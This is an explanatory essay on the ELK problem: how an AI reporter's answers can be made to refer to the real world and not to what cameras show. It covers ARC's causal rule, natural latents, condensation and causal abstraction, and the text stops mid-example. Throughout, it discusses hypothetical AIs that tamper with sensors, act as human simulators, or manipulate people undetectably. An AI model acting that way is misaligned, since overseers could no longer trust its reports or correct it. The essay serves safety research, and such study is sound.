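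In the strawberry case, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. ARC doesn't require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", since it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. But people can keep asking why the thing on the plate has the properties of a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. For the manufactured object, the best explanation in human terms might be that something happened that people don't understand. That answer is enough to tell them that the object has no ordinary history.

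The last case involves tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because a machine has influenced one of his neurons. ARC would accept the explanation "randomness", because people have no further explanation for why he said 7 and treat the details of his neurons as noise. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would explain this answer by saying that he knows it and is telling the truth. If a machine has taken over that part of his brain and worked out the answer itself, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school. People can be right or wrong about where his answer came from without knowing how memory works.

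### Matching a word to the cause of a pattern

The verdicts follow a common rule, that a word refers to whatever produces the correlations people use it to explain. "The same chair" refers to what normally keeps a chair looking the same over time, and "miasma" refers to what normally makes people fall ill together. When people treat something as noise, as with Bob's choice of 7, the rule does not require any further explanation of it.

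The Alignment Research Center later applied the rule to a small world in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. In its example, scientists watch the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on about 0.1% of time steps. If they fired independently, B would follow A by exactly 100 steps about 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists see this pattern 100 times as often. They suppose that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing that it consists of five live cells. They then train a model to predict the sensor readings.

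Under ARC's rule, "glider" refers to whatever in the model accounts for the correlation between the sensors. Other things may account for a tiny part of it, including machines built to fool the scientists. So the scientists set a threshold, perhaps 99.9% of the correlation, and count a new case as a glider only if every explanation that covers that much in training also covers the new case. If one glider sets off sensor A and a different one sets off sensor B 100 steps later, the scientists have not seen a glider travel between them.

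The post also applies the rule to strawberries and gives firmer verdicts than the 2021 report did. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count, but a laboratory imitation does not. Neither does an atom-for-atom copy or a berry from a plant grown with a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome. In each excluded case, the usual properties occur together for an unusual reason. The author first thought excluding the atomic copy was a bug but came to think it was right, because an AI that moves a person across a room should not be free to kill them and put a perfect copy on the other side.

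Many people would call the berry with the synthesised genome a strawberry. Here ARC's rule fits a cautious policy about which objects to trust better than it fits ordinary usage. Such caution is sensible in a safety method, but a case that is clear under the rule may not be clear to people who use the word.

The rule also has trouble with causes that have causes of their own. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in training, and the AI later stops a real thief with an ingenious defence. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* acknowledges that, under the rule, the defence might then look as suspicious as tampering with the camera, since in both cases the diamond appears on the screen for a new reason. Vaniver, a reader of the forum version (paulfchristiano, 2022), objected that in the typical important case, we want things to happen for unusual reasons.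 Christiano replied that a patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for an unusual one.

That reply depends on separating the patient's health from everything that led to it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or the AI stops a thief, the events affect both sensors through the diamond being safe. A thief who tampers with both sensors can get the same readings, but the tampering doesn't affect them through the diamond being safe. So "the diamond is safe" should refer to the point closest to the sensors where their normal causal histories meet. ARC's gliders post describes a similar idea, but its author isn't sure it will work.

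### Why clear answers might be enough for safety

ELK restricted to clear questions is called narrow elicitation. It covers questions that people already understand, where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. Their argument has four steps:

1. If AI keeps people safe and leaves them free to grow wiser, they can leave hard questions about what they want to their future selves.
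2. While things are going well, it is clear that people are alive, healthy and happy.
3. If this becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong.
4. So people don't need correct answers in unclear cases.

The third step is the weak point. In an unclear case, a reporter might still answer "yes, everyone is safe", and narrow elicitation doesn't count this as a failure. The owner would need to have caught the problem earlier, when some question about it still had a clear answer. A gradual change, such as replacing a person's neurons one at a time, might never include such a moment. One reply, based on the chair example, is that the owner could ask why the person seems the same. The answer "Because nothing unusual has happened to them" could be clearly wrong even when it is unclear whether they are the same person.

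For this reason, the focus is on how a reassuring picture came about. The screen might show a film, automata, actors, or the original people with machines controlling some of their neurons. Each of these breaks the normal chain of causes and could look normal only because someone had worked to make it so. The reporter doesn't have to describe the trick. It can say that the scene looks normal by chance, as long as it doesn't claim that ordinary people are doing ordinary things.

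The authors also sketch how narrow answers could guide an AI's long-term plans. A person would use the reporter to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now and choose which to trust with further decisions. They might prefer the one who has eaten to the one who missed a meal. The chosen version would pick a successor in the same way, and so on, until a much wiser delegate could judge the distant future. The authors admit that small errors could accumulate along the chain, but point out that people already run this risk when they make choices that change who they become.

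A more serious difficulty is manipulation that leaves no sign people can recognise. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips, having noticed nothing wrong in between. With narrow elicitation, people can't distinguish ordinary noise from a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand.

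The authors propose comparing many possible futures that looked equally good beforehand, including some in which the person saw other advertisements. If almost all versions of the person dislike the paperclip outcome, that outcome probably results from manipulation. This requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may be a separate unsolved problem. Averaging can also give the wrong result. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, sanity would be the unusual outcome. In that case, the authors would favour the conditions closest to what people are used to. They call the general approach their current best guess, so the safety argument depends on a second piece of work that narrow elicitation doesn't supply.

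### Tiny machines that people have no words for

Christiano had raised a related worry earlier in 2021, in the essay that introduced the two world models. The mapping c discards whatever the human model cannot represent. Suppose an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that could easily overpower people. Once c translates the plan, people may seem to be in control, because the machines don't appear in the human model. A perfect direct translator would then give a reassuring answer.

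He had expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, mainly because events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. Suppose the machines bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that, after long reflection, people choose to make more paperclips. Even without a concept of the machines, people could notice that these events together favour paperclips and conclude that their thinking had gone wrong.

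One objection is that the AI might know about the machines without knowing what they will do decades later. Christiano replied that an AI that uses them to cause trouble must reason, at least abstractly, about their long-term effects. People need access to that reasoning, and they can understand its conclusions even if they can't understand the machines. He thought that if computers made of the machines did the reasoning instead, the AI would have to reason about those computers or simulate them, and people could translate the knowledge from there.

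He described this view as tentative, and it assumes that people's AI is otherwise as capable as any AI working against them. Under this view the ontology mismatch matters less, but c is still needed. The reporter still has to translate "people will end up making paperclips" correctly, and a human simulator would get this sort of statement wrong if someone had tampered with the evidence.

### Finding the cause, and running out of clear cases

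The rule from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes that someone can find what produces a correlation inside a network. ARC's post on anomaly detection acknowledges that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation" for this purpose, and that finding explanations might prove impossible. Even if explanations exist, there may be no efficient way to tell two different mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers this possibility and proposes looking for some other feature that distinguishes tampering. Without a way to find causes, the rule still describes what people want from a reporter, and a breaker can still apply it in a world they invent, but an engineer can't use it to decide which part of a real network to read.

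The other objection is that clear cases may run out as models become stranger. If a predictor is strange enough, it becomes less clear whether it knew that a thief took the diamond, because people may be unable to agree on which feature of its tangled computation tracks the diamond. The theft itself remains just as clear, since it is a fact about the vault. Christiano and colleagues reply that if researchers ever get as far as arguing about what a model really knew, they will already have made significant progress. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to choose the next research problem, but a company deciding whether to deploy a model would need to settle what the model knew.

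If AI produces unfamiliar medicines and materials, more of the questions people care about will be borderline cases. The paper advises being conservative and leaving such cases to wiser successors. This would protect people, but it could mean refusing beneficial changes because people don't understand their causes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its priorities. In October 2024, ARC wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that it no longer pursued most of the approaches in the ELK report. On ARC's blog, one researcher called its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 the fastest they had seen since 2022. ARC's home page in 2026 describes its current work as predicting neural networks' outputs more accurately than random sampling can. The page still refers readers to the ELK report for the broader agenda, and ARC still considers an algorithm unsatisfactory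 if it can see any plausible way for the algorithm to break down.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* contains the most direct recent comment on the reference problem. In it, an ARC researcher gives his own views, not the organisation's. He hopes that ARC will one day be able to tell whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons, but says that nobody has stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture. The work is mostly on hold, and he lists it as optional in ARC's plan. The plan does require a mathematically defined standard of good behaviour, which he considers its most neglected part. He favours an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self, much as the 2021 report proposed. In his view, the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good is a real technical problem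 that ARC's tools would have to address.

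## The view that structure in the world fixes reference

ARC's rule involves finding the cause of a pattern inside a network. Another line of research starts from the world that both models describe. The world may have joints, meaning divisions that any good predictor has to represent. If so, a person's world model and an AI's would both contain these divisions, and the intended mapping c would match each division in one model to the same division in the other. The philosopher David Lewis held a related view, that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to refer to.

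### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a mass killing in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't reveal the killing, the person ranks that world as high as the others. If the AI shows some graves, probably in a news broadcast, it may only learn that the person prefers killings that stay out of the news.

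An obvious remedy is to have the AI pursue the things people value and ignore their estimates of those things. Wentworth thinks this raises a harder problem, which he illustrates with ghosts. Someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about this wish, because it may make sense only within the person's world model.

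Wentworth treats a person as an agent who maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. The person's utility depends on the true values of latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, even though the person may never learn those values. It depends hardly at all on the light that reaches the person's eyes. If an AI tries to help using the person's world model, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the quantities that the person's utility depends on may not be defined.

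The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to explain what "correspond" means. In the notation used earlier, solving it means specifying c and explaining what makes c correct.

Wentworth doesn't expect every latent to have a counterpart, and gives perpetual motion machines as another example that probably has none. He is more hopeful about trees, because the same pattern occurs in many places and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien with a very different world model could notice this, because the pattern helps anyone make predictions.

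Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, warns that people had been conflating several related problems, and that the whole discussion assumes an interest in getting AI to learn human values. ELK requires less, because the vault's owner only needs an AI whose answers are about the diamond, not one that knows how much they value it. A theory of correspondence also leaves some of the value problem open. For example, on learning that there are no ghosts, one person might drop a wish about them, and another might decide that the wish was really about honouring the dead.

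### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model, whatever form that model takes. They find it encouraging that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have mostly worked out the candidate referents before hearing the word. They also cite signs that trained networks tend to converge on similar representations, but this tendency falls short of the guarantee they want.

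Let L be a latent in the person's model and L′ a latent in the AI's. Both models make predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be what happens in two different places or at two different times. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. H(L | X₁) is the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows X₁. I(X₁; X₂ | L) is the average amount that X₁ reveals about X₂ to someone who already knows L. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

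- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. The error is I(X₁; X₂ | L), which is zero when the condition holds exactly.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone. The error is the larger of H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk.

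The translation theorem assumes that the person and the AI assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each of their latents satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, L is a function of L′ for every L′ the AI might use if and only if L also satisfies redundancy. L being a function of L′ means that the value of L can be worked out from the value of L′.

The "only if" half has a short proof. The AI could use X₁ as its latent, because once X₁ is known, learning it again adds no information about X₂. It could use X₂ for the same reason. A latent that is a function of every permitted L′ must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

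Wentworth and Lorell prove the other half with diagrams. The LessWrong post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof in algebra. An argument of the algebraic kind can go as follows:

1. Someone who knows L′ and then learns X₁ is left with at most H(L | X₁) bits of uncertainty about L. So H(L | L′) is at most H(L | X₁) plus whatever X₁ reveals about L beyond L′.
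2. X₂ determines L, except for H(L | X₂) bits. So what X₁ reveals about L beyond L′ is at most what it reveals about X₂ beyond L′, plus H(L | X₂).
3. Putting these together, H(L | L′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L′) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂).

If the mediation error of L′ is at most ε_med and the redundancy error of L is at most ε_red, the AI's latent L′ therefore determines the person's latent L to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. When all the errors are zero, L′ determines L completely. If L′ is also a natural latent, the same argument works in the other direction, so each latent determines the other.

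This improves on the assumption that an AI will have a separate internal item for each human concept. In an earlier example, the predictor stored k, for a fake feed, and a second quantity u, but had no separate item for d, the diamond. The theorem still applies, because L′ can be all of the AI's latents together, and d is a function of k and u. But the theorem only shows that a suitable function exists. The function might be hard to find or take too long to compute, as with a well-encrypted message whose contents depend entirely on the ciphertext and the key.

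Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that some quantity computed from X₁ always equal some quantity computed from X₂, and that X₁ and X₂ be independent given that quantity. Most interesting cases meet these conditions only approximately, so the approximation errors matter.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a bag contains two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two equal batches, X₁ and X₂. The person's latent L is which coin it is. The AI's model might have no such item and might instead represent the density of the metal at thousands of points. As long as the AI's latent makes the two batches independent, the mediation error is zero and the bound comes entirely from redundancy:

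| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch (bits) | Most uncertainty that can remain for someone who knows L′ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| 9 | 0.0046 | 0.009 |

The initial uncertainty about the coin is only one bit, so the guarantee is nearly useless with single flips. With nine flips in a batch, the AI's description of the metal must almost completely determine which coin it is.

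Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree, but they may differ if the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem implies that it determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately reduces this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its median exactly.

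Wentworth and Lorell's general bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each, rather than as 1,000 separate observables.

### Condensation

Natural latents pick out one piece of shared information at a time, but a world model contains many concepts at different levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, addresses whole systems of latents. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it with ordinary data compression, which makes a file as short as possible but usually unreadable until someone decompresses all of it. Condensation organises data so that people can answer particular questions while retrieving as little of it as possible.

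Demski gives the example of an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Information that two questions share is therefore best kept in one notebook with both tags, because with separate copies the clerk would fetch the same text twice whenever a visitor asked both questions.

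For example, suppose each of two cameras records two bits. One bit, the same on both cameras, is whether a diamond appears in the picture, and the other is random static in that camera. A visitor may ask for the record of one camera or of both:

| Arrangement of notebooks | Bits fetched for one camera | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for each camera's record | 2 | 4 |
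| A shared notebook for the picture, plus one for each camera's static | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement with a shared notebook reaches the minimum in both columns. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if it reaches the minimum for every set of questions. In his mathematical version, the records are "given variables", the notebooks are latent variables, and the tags specify which latents contribute to which given variables. The quantity being minimised is measured in bits of uncertainty. A specialised notebook may rely on more general ones that the clerk always fetches with it.

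Perfect condensation again requires redundancy, since each latent must be a function of any one of the given variables it contributes to. The latents must also have a suitable pattern of independence. A natural latent is the simple case with one shared notebook. Condensation also includes the private remainders, such as the static, which Wentworth and Lorell's theory leaves out.

Eisenstat's theorem concerns two agents who condense the same given variables. If both condensations are perfect, each latent in one, together with all the more general latents above it, determines the corresponding bundle in the other. The bundles are needed because a specialised latent may make sense only alongside the more general ones. If the condensations are nearly perfect, the correspondence is approximate. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) summarises the claim as saying that there is a right answer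 to what the concepts in some data are.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, is more cautious about how often this happens. He describes a looser standard, "almost perfect condensation", under which a latent need not be recoverable from a single variable, but any large enough group of the variables it contributes to must nearly determine it. In his example, the latents are the biases of many dice and each observation is the sum of two rolls, so finding a die's bias takes many sums.

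Under this standard, latents match one to one only if the variables they contribute to are different enough. Otherwise each latent in one model may depend on a small set of latents in the other. This happens with a random walk, which moves up or down by one step at a time. Two agents might summarise the walk by its position at different sets of times. Both summaries are good, but no latent in one exactly matches a latent in the other, so each agent has to combine several.

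Visual scenes may be harder still, because a latent for the rough shape of a tree and a latent for one of its branches involve overlapping parts of the picture. Eisenstat sees reasons to think that many natural scenes won't have an almost perfect condensation, and he would like to find examples less artificial than the dice. The difficulty with visual scenes matters for ELK because the predictor's data are video.

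Demski also notes that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately, that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by its results. One reader of Demski's essay asked why the theory should give any hope for interpretability, given that different AIs may not share any data structures. The reply was that they provably do share them under some conditions, which is some evidence that they will more generally. The reader remained pessimistic about theories that need questionable assumptions even for their most general theorems.

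According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would prefer one that allows agents to share concepts without assuming a single correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect this preference. When condensation's conditions hold, there is one correct set of latents, apart from differences in labelling.

### When the probabilities differ

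Both theories compare two sets of latents under a single probability distribution. The translation theorem assumes that the agents agree about X₁ and X₂, and Eisenstat's theorem starts from one distribution over the given variables. ELK is hard because the AI and its overseers don't agree. In the earlier hacked-camera example, the person was almost sure the cat was real and the AI was almost sure it was fake. The agents may still agree about some pair of observables, which is all the agreement the translation theorem requires, but someone has to find that pair.

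Part of the theorem still holds when the person and the AI assign different probabilities. The person has one rule for reading L from X₁ and another for reading it from X₂. If the AI also expects these two readings to match, L satisfies redundancy under the AI's own probabilities, and the proof works with those probabilities throughout. In the two-coin example, the AI might be 99% sure that the coin is the one that favours heads, while the person thinks both equally likely. This difference doesn't affect the translation, provided the AI expects the two batches to indicate the same coin. If L has two possible values and the AI expects a mismatch 1% of the time, the error grows by at most about 0.08 bits.

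The agents' natural latents may still differ greatly, even when each agent gives the other's view some probability. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰.

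The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is only about 50 bits here, roughly the amount of evidence needed to change one agent's mind. For the agent who trusts the channel, the natural latent is the entire input, which contains a million bits of information. For the other agent, nothing is shared, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. A small divergence is therefore compatible with a very large difference in latents, so no bound of the kind Wentworth and Lorell wanted can hold.

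The channel could be the link between the vault and its camera. An owner who trusts the feed has a latent for "what is in the room, as the picture shows", but an AI that has read the command log may not have one.

Some readers of the post questioned whether this is a flaw. One argued that a small amount of information should sometimes change how people divide up a system, as when a single experiment settles which of two theories of the brain is right. Another reply was that realistic agents would keep separate latents for the two hypotheses and weigh them against each other, instead of looking for one latent that covers the mixture. People do seem to think this way about rival theories. Keeping hypotheses separate would help with ELK, because an AI that kept a hypothesis in which the camera works could express the owner's concept within it. But the translation theorem doesn't require the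 AI to do this.

Wentworth and Lorell suggested building a latent by resampling, which means drawing a new value for each observable from its probability distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but their implications about the channel differ by only about 100 bits. In July 2024, they added a general bound for such latents to the *Tiny Mixtures* post. They called the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

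Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood disproved a later claim, made by Wentworth and Lorell in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), that redrawing a latent from an observable approximately preserves redundancy. Lorell (2025) reported this and gave a new proof that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit. The new proof covers mediation as well as redundancy. The translation theorem doesn't depend on either resampling result.

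The change of measure also makes the channel example less surprising. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' distributions is almost one bit, the maximum possible. They looked close only because 50 bits is small compared with a million.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each of them. A person and an AI who disagree could therefore still share such a latent. It would have to be natural whichever of them is right, which rules out "the diamond is where the picture shows it."

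### When every camera shows the same fake

The conditions may pick out the wrong latent even when the owner and the AI agree perfectly about probabilities. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, so d is 1 with probability 1/2. Two cameras watch the room. Once in 1,000 cases, regardless of where the diamond is, a single device feeds both cameras a fake picture of it. The owner and the AI agree on all of this.

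Either camera then shows a diamond whenever "d or k" is true. This quantity, the picture, is an exact natural latent. Both cameras reveal it, and for someone who knows it, neither camera adds anything about the other. The diamond itself is only an approximate natural latent. The results change if each camera has its own faking device and the two devices work independently:

| Latent | One device feeds both cameras: mediation error | One device feeds both cameras: redundancy error | Independent devices: mediation error | Independent devices: redundancy error |
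|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond, d | 0.0057 bits | 0.0057 bits | 0 | 0.0057 bits |
| The picture on camera 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0114 bits |

When independent devices control the two cameras, the diamond fits better than the picture, because it is the only thing that usually makes the cameras agree. This supports the idea behind the theory, since separate lines of evidence converge on the diamond. But when one device controls both cameras, they have something else in common that fits even better, and adding more cameras doesn't help if the same device feeds them all.

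An error of 0.0057 bits would be negligible for most purposes, but it is an average over all cases. The picture and the diamond differ only in the 1 case in 2,000 where the vault is empty and the feed is fake. The vault's search procedure looks for plans whose footage will rate well, so it could make this case common. A latent that was nearly right on the original distribution would then be wrong when the owner needed it.

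Exact redundancy causes a further problem when the observables are footage, because the footage alone then determines L. One could get from the AI's latent to the person's by predicting the footage and reading L from it, as the indirect mapping c* does. For such a latent, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so the theorem is strongest in the cases where ELK was not difficult to begin with.

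A defender can reply that the observables needn't be footage. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include chunks of gas, which nobody sees directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be the states of the two halves of the space the diamond occupies on the pedestal. Either half would normally be enough to tell whether the diamond is there, and a device that feeds false images to the cameras doesn't affect either half. The presence of the diamond is then a natural latent in the right sense.

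But the owner and the AI now have to agree about the states of two small regions of the vault, and the owner has to know which of the AI's variables represent them. This is the same problem as before, applied to smaller objects. The shared observables have the same role as the one relation that Newman thought we must know directly. Structure can fix a good deal more once something else has fixed what those observables are.

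Condensation has the same difficulty with its given variables. Demski suggests thinking of these variables as questions of interest, which may involve concepts that someone already has. The question "Would a person in the room be able to pick up the diamond?" would be useful to include, but the AI and the owner would first have to mean the same thing by it.

The looser standard of almost perfect condensation allows for some faulty evidence. Suppose forty reliable instruments indicate whether the diamond is there, and a device can corrupt a known set of ten of them. Any eleven instruments include at least one that the device can't corrupt, so any eleven determine whether the diamond is there, and the diamond can be a separate latent. If the device can corrupt all forty, the readings have only the picture in common.

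## The view that the model's inner workings fix reference

If every instrument shows the same fake, the readings alone can't distinguish the diamond from a picture of it. But the owner also has the predictor, and can inspect and alter every number in it. Many philosophers hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its causal role, which is what normally causes it and what it affects. On this view, a feature of the predictor represents the diamond if the diamond's presence normally sets it and changing it alters the forecast as removing the diamond would.

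Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions of this kind. The feature must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information in its task, and the feature must be capable of being wrong. A probe, which is a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens. Such experiments might also answer Putnam, since they aren't further sentences that would themselves need interpreting.

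### Matching states by how they change

De Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises is an early attempt to match two world models by their workings. Its models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step an agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and that state produces an observation. The agent's old and new models share actions and observations but have different hidden states.

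A translation φ turns each new state into probabilities over the old states, and a second translation ψ goes the other way. De Blanc chooses them by bisimulation, which requires that each model can simulate the other. Let Tₓ be the old model's table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and A its table of probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. T′ₓ and A′ are the new model's tables. The aim is to make four approximations as close as possible:

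- T′ₓ ≈ ψTₓφ. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give the new model's own prediction.
- Tₓ ≈ φT′ₓψ. The same should hold in the other direction.
- A′ ≈ Aφ. A new state and its translation should predict the same observations.
- A ≈ A′ψ. So should an old state and its translation.

A search program adjusts φ and ψ to reduce the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides.

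In the paper's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
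|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal therefore carries over to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The simulation is only approximate, because the old model has four squares and the new one has five. If the agent starts in the middle square and moves right, the new model puts it in square 4 for certain. Going through the old model and back gives a probability of only 36% for square 4 and about 50% for the right end.

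This method ignores the labels on the hidden states but uses the shared actions and observations. These tie the two structures together at known points, which is more than Newman thought Russell was entitled to. Relying on shared observations also makes the method weak as a solution to ELK, because those observations can be misleading.

Suppose the owner's model of the vault has two states, "diamond there" and "diamond gone", and the screen shows a diamond only in the first. The predictor has a third state, in which the diamond is gone and a device fakes the picture. Bisimulation has to match this third state to one of the owner's two, and "diamond there" is the better match because it predicts a diamond on the screen. A human simulator would give the same answer. Adding a state for faked feeds to the owner's model helps only if some action, such as cutting power to the device, has visibly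 different results when the diamond is there and when the feed is fake. The owner's model must also predict that difference correctly.

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues expect bisimulation to fail on the same kind of counterexample as the training rules they examined. They add that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who never claimed a solution for the worst case. He calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

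### Turning the camera a little to the left

Christiano's 2021 essay on the two world models suggests comparing how the models handle changes. In the cat example, the intended mapping c keeps REAL′ and FAKE′ apart, while the indirect mapping c* in effect sends both to REAL. From these two states alone, it may be hard to tell which mapping is right. But in some states close to FAKE′, the hack is a little clumsier and a person can see that something is wrong. The indirect mapping sends those states to somewhere near FAKE. Unlike the intended mapping, it therefore jumps from REAL to FAKE when the AI's state has barely changed.

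Christiano wasn't sure that continuity was the right property to ask for, so he proposed something more general. Let t be a change described in ordinary language, such as "the camera turned a little to the left". Let f(t, s) be the human trajectory that results from applying this change to s, and f′(t, s′) the AI's trajectory that results from applying it to s′. (This f is unrelated to the earlier function from the predictor's states to the world.) The condition is

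c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Making the change in the AI's model and then translating (left) should give the same result as translating first and then making the change in the human's model (right).

Suppose the hacked feed is a fixed recording of a cat. If the camera turns in FAKE′, the picture stays the same, and a person who knows that the camera turned will suspect the feed. Turning the camera first and then applying c* therefore leads to a state near FAKE. Applying c* first leads to REAL, where turning the camera only moves the cat across the picture. The two orders give different results, so c* fails. A better hack that shifts the picture as the camera turns would remove this difference.

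Christiano couldn't get the idea to work because nobody has f′. "The camera turned a little to the left" is a human description, and finding the change it describes in the AI's model is another translation problem. Training could solve it badly by producing an f′ that uses c*. This f′ would predict the footage, infer the human state, apply f to that state, and pick an AI state whose footage matches the result. Then c* would satisfy the condition by construction. Continuity might still help if small changes to the AI's internal code always meant small changes in the world it represents, but he thought such assumptions were very brittle.

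### Swapping parts of a computation

Researchers who study a network's inner workings don't need to learn f′, because they can specify a change by naming the units to alter. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such changes show that a network carries out a given algorithm.

A causal model consists of variables and, for each one, a rule that computes its value from other variables. Both a neural network and a short algorithm fit this description. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. To compare a network L with an algorithm H, one needs a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues require that, for every permitted intervention i,

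τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run gives the values of all the variables at the end of the computation. This has the same form as Christiano's condition. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the outcome must be the same.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a stricter definition, called constructive abstraction. It assigns each variable its own block of network units, with no overlap between blocks, and a rule for reading the variable's value from that block.

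Researchers usually test such a claim with interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the values in the block.
2. Run the network on another input, called the base, but hold the block at the recorded values.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
4. Check that the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

#### A network that compares two pairs

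In an example adapted from Geiger and colleagues, the input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether the numbers match in both pairs, x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄, or in neither. The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ equals x₂ and 0 otherwise, sets B₂ to 1 if x₃ equals x₄ and 0 otherwise, and outputs "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

The network has four units in its first layer:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
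- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it differs. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

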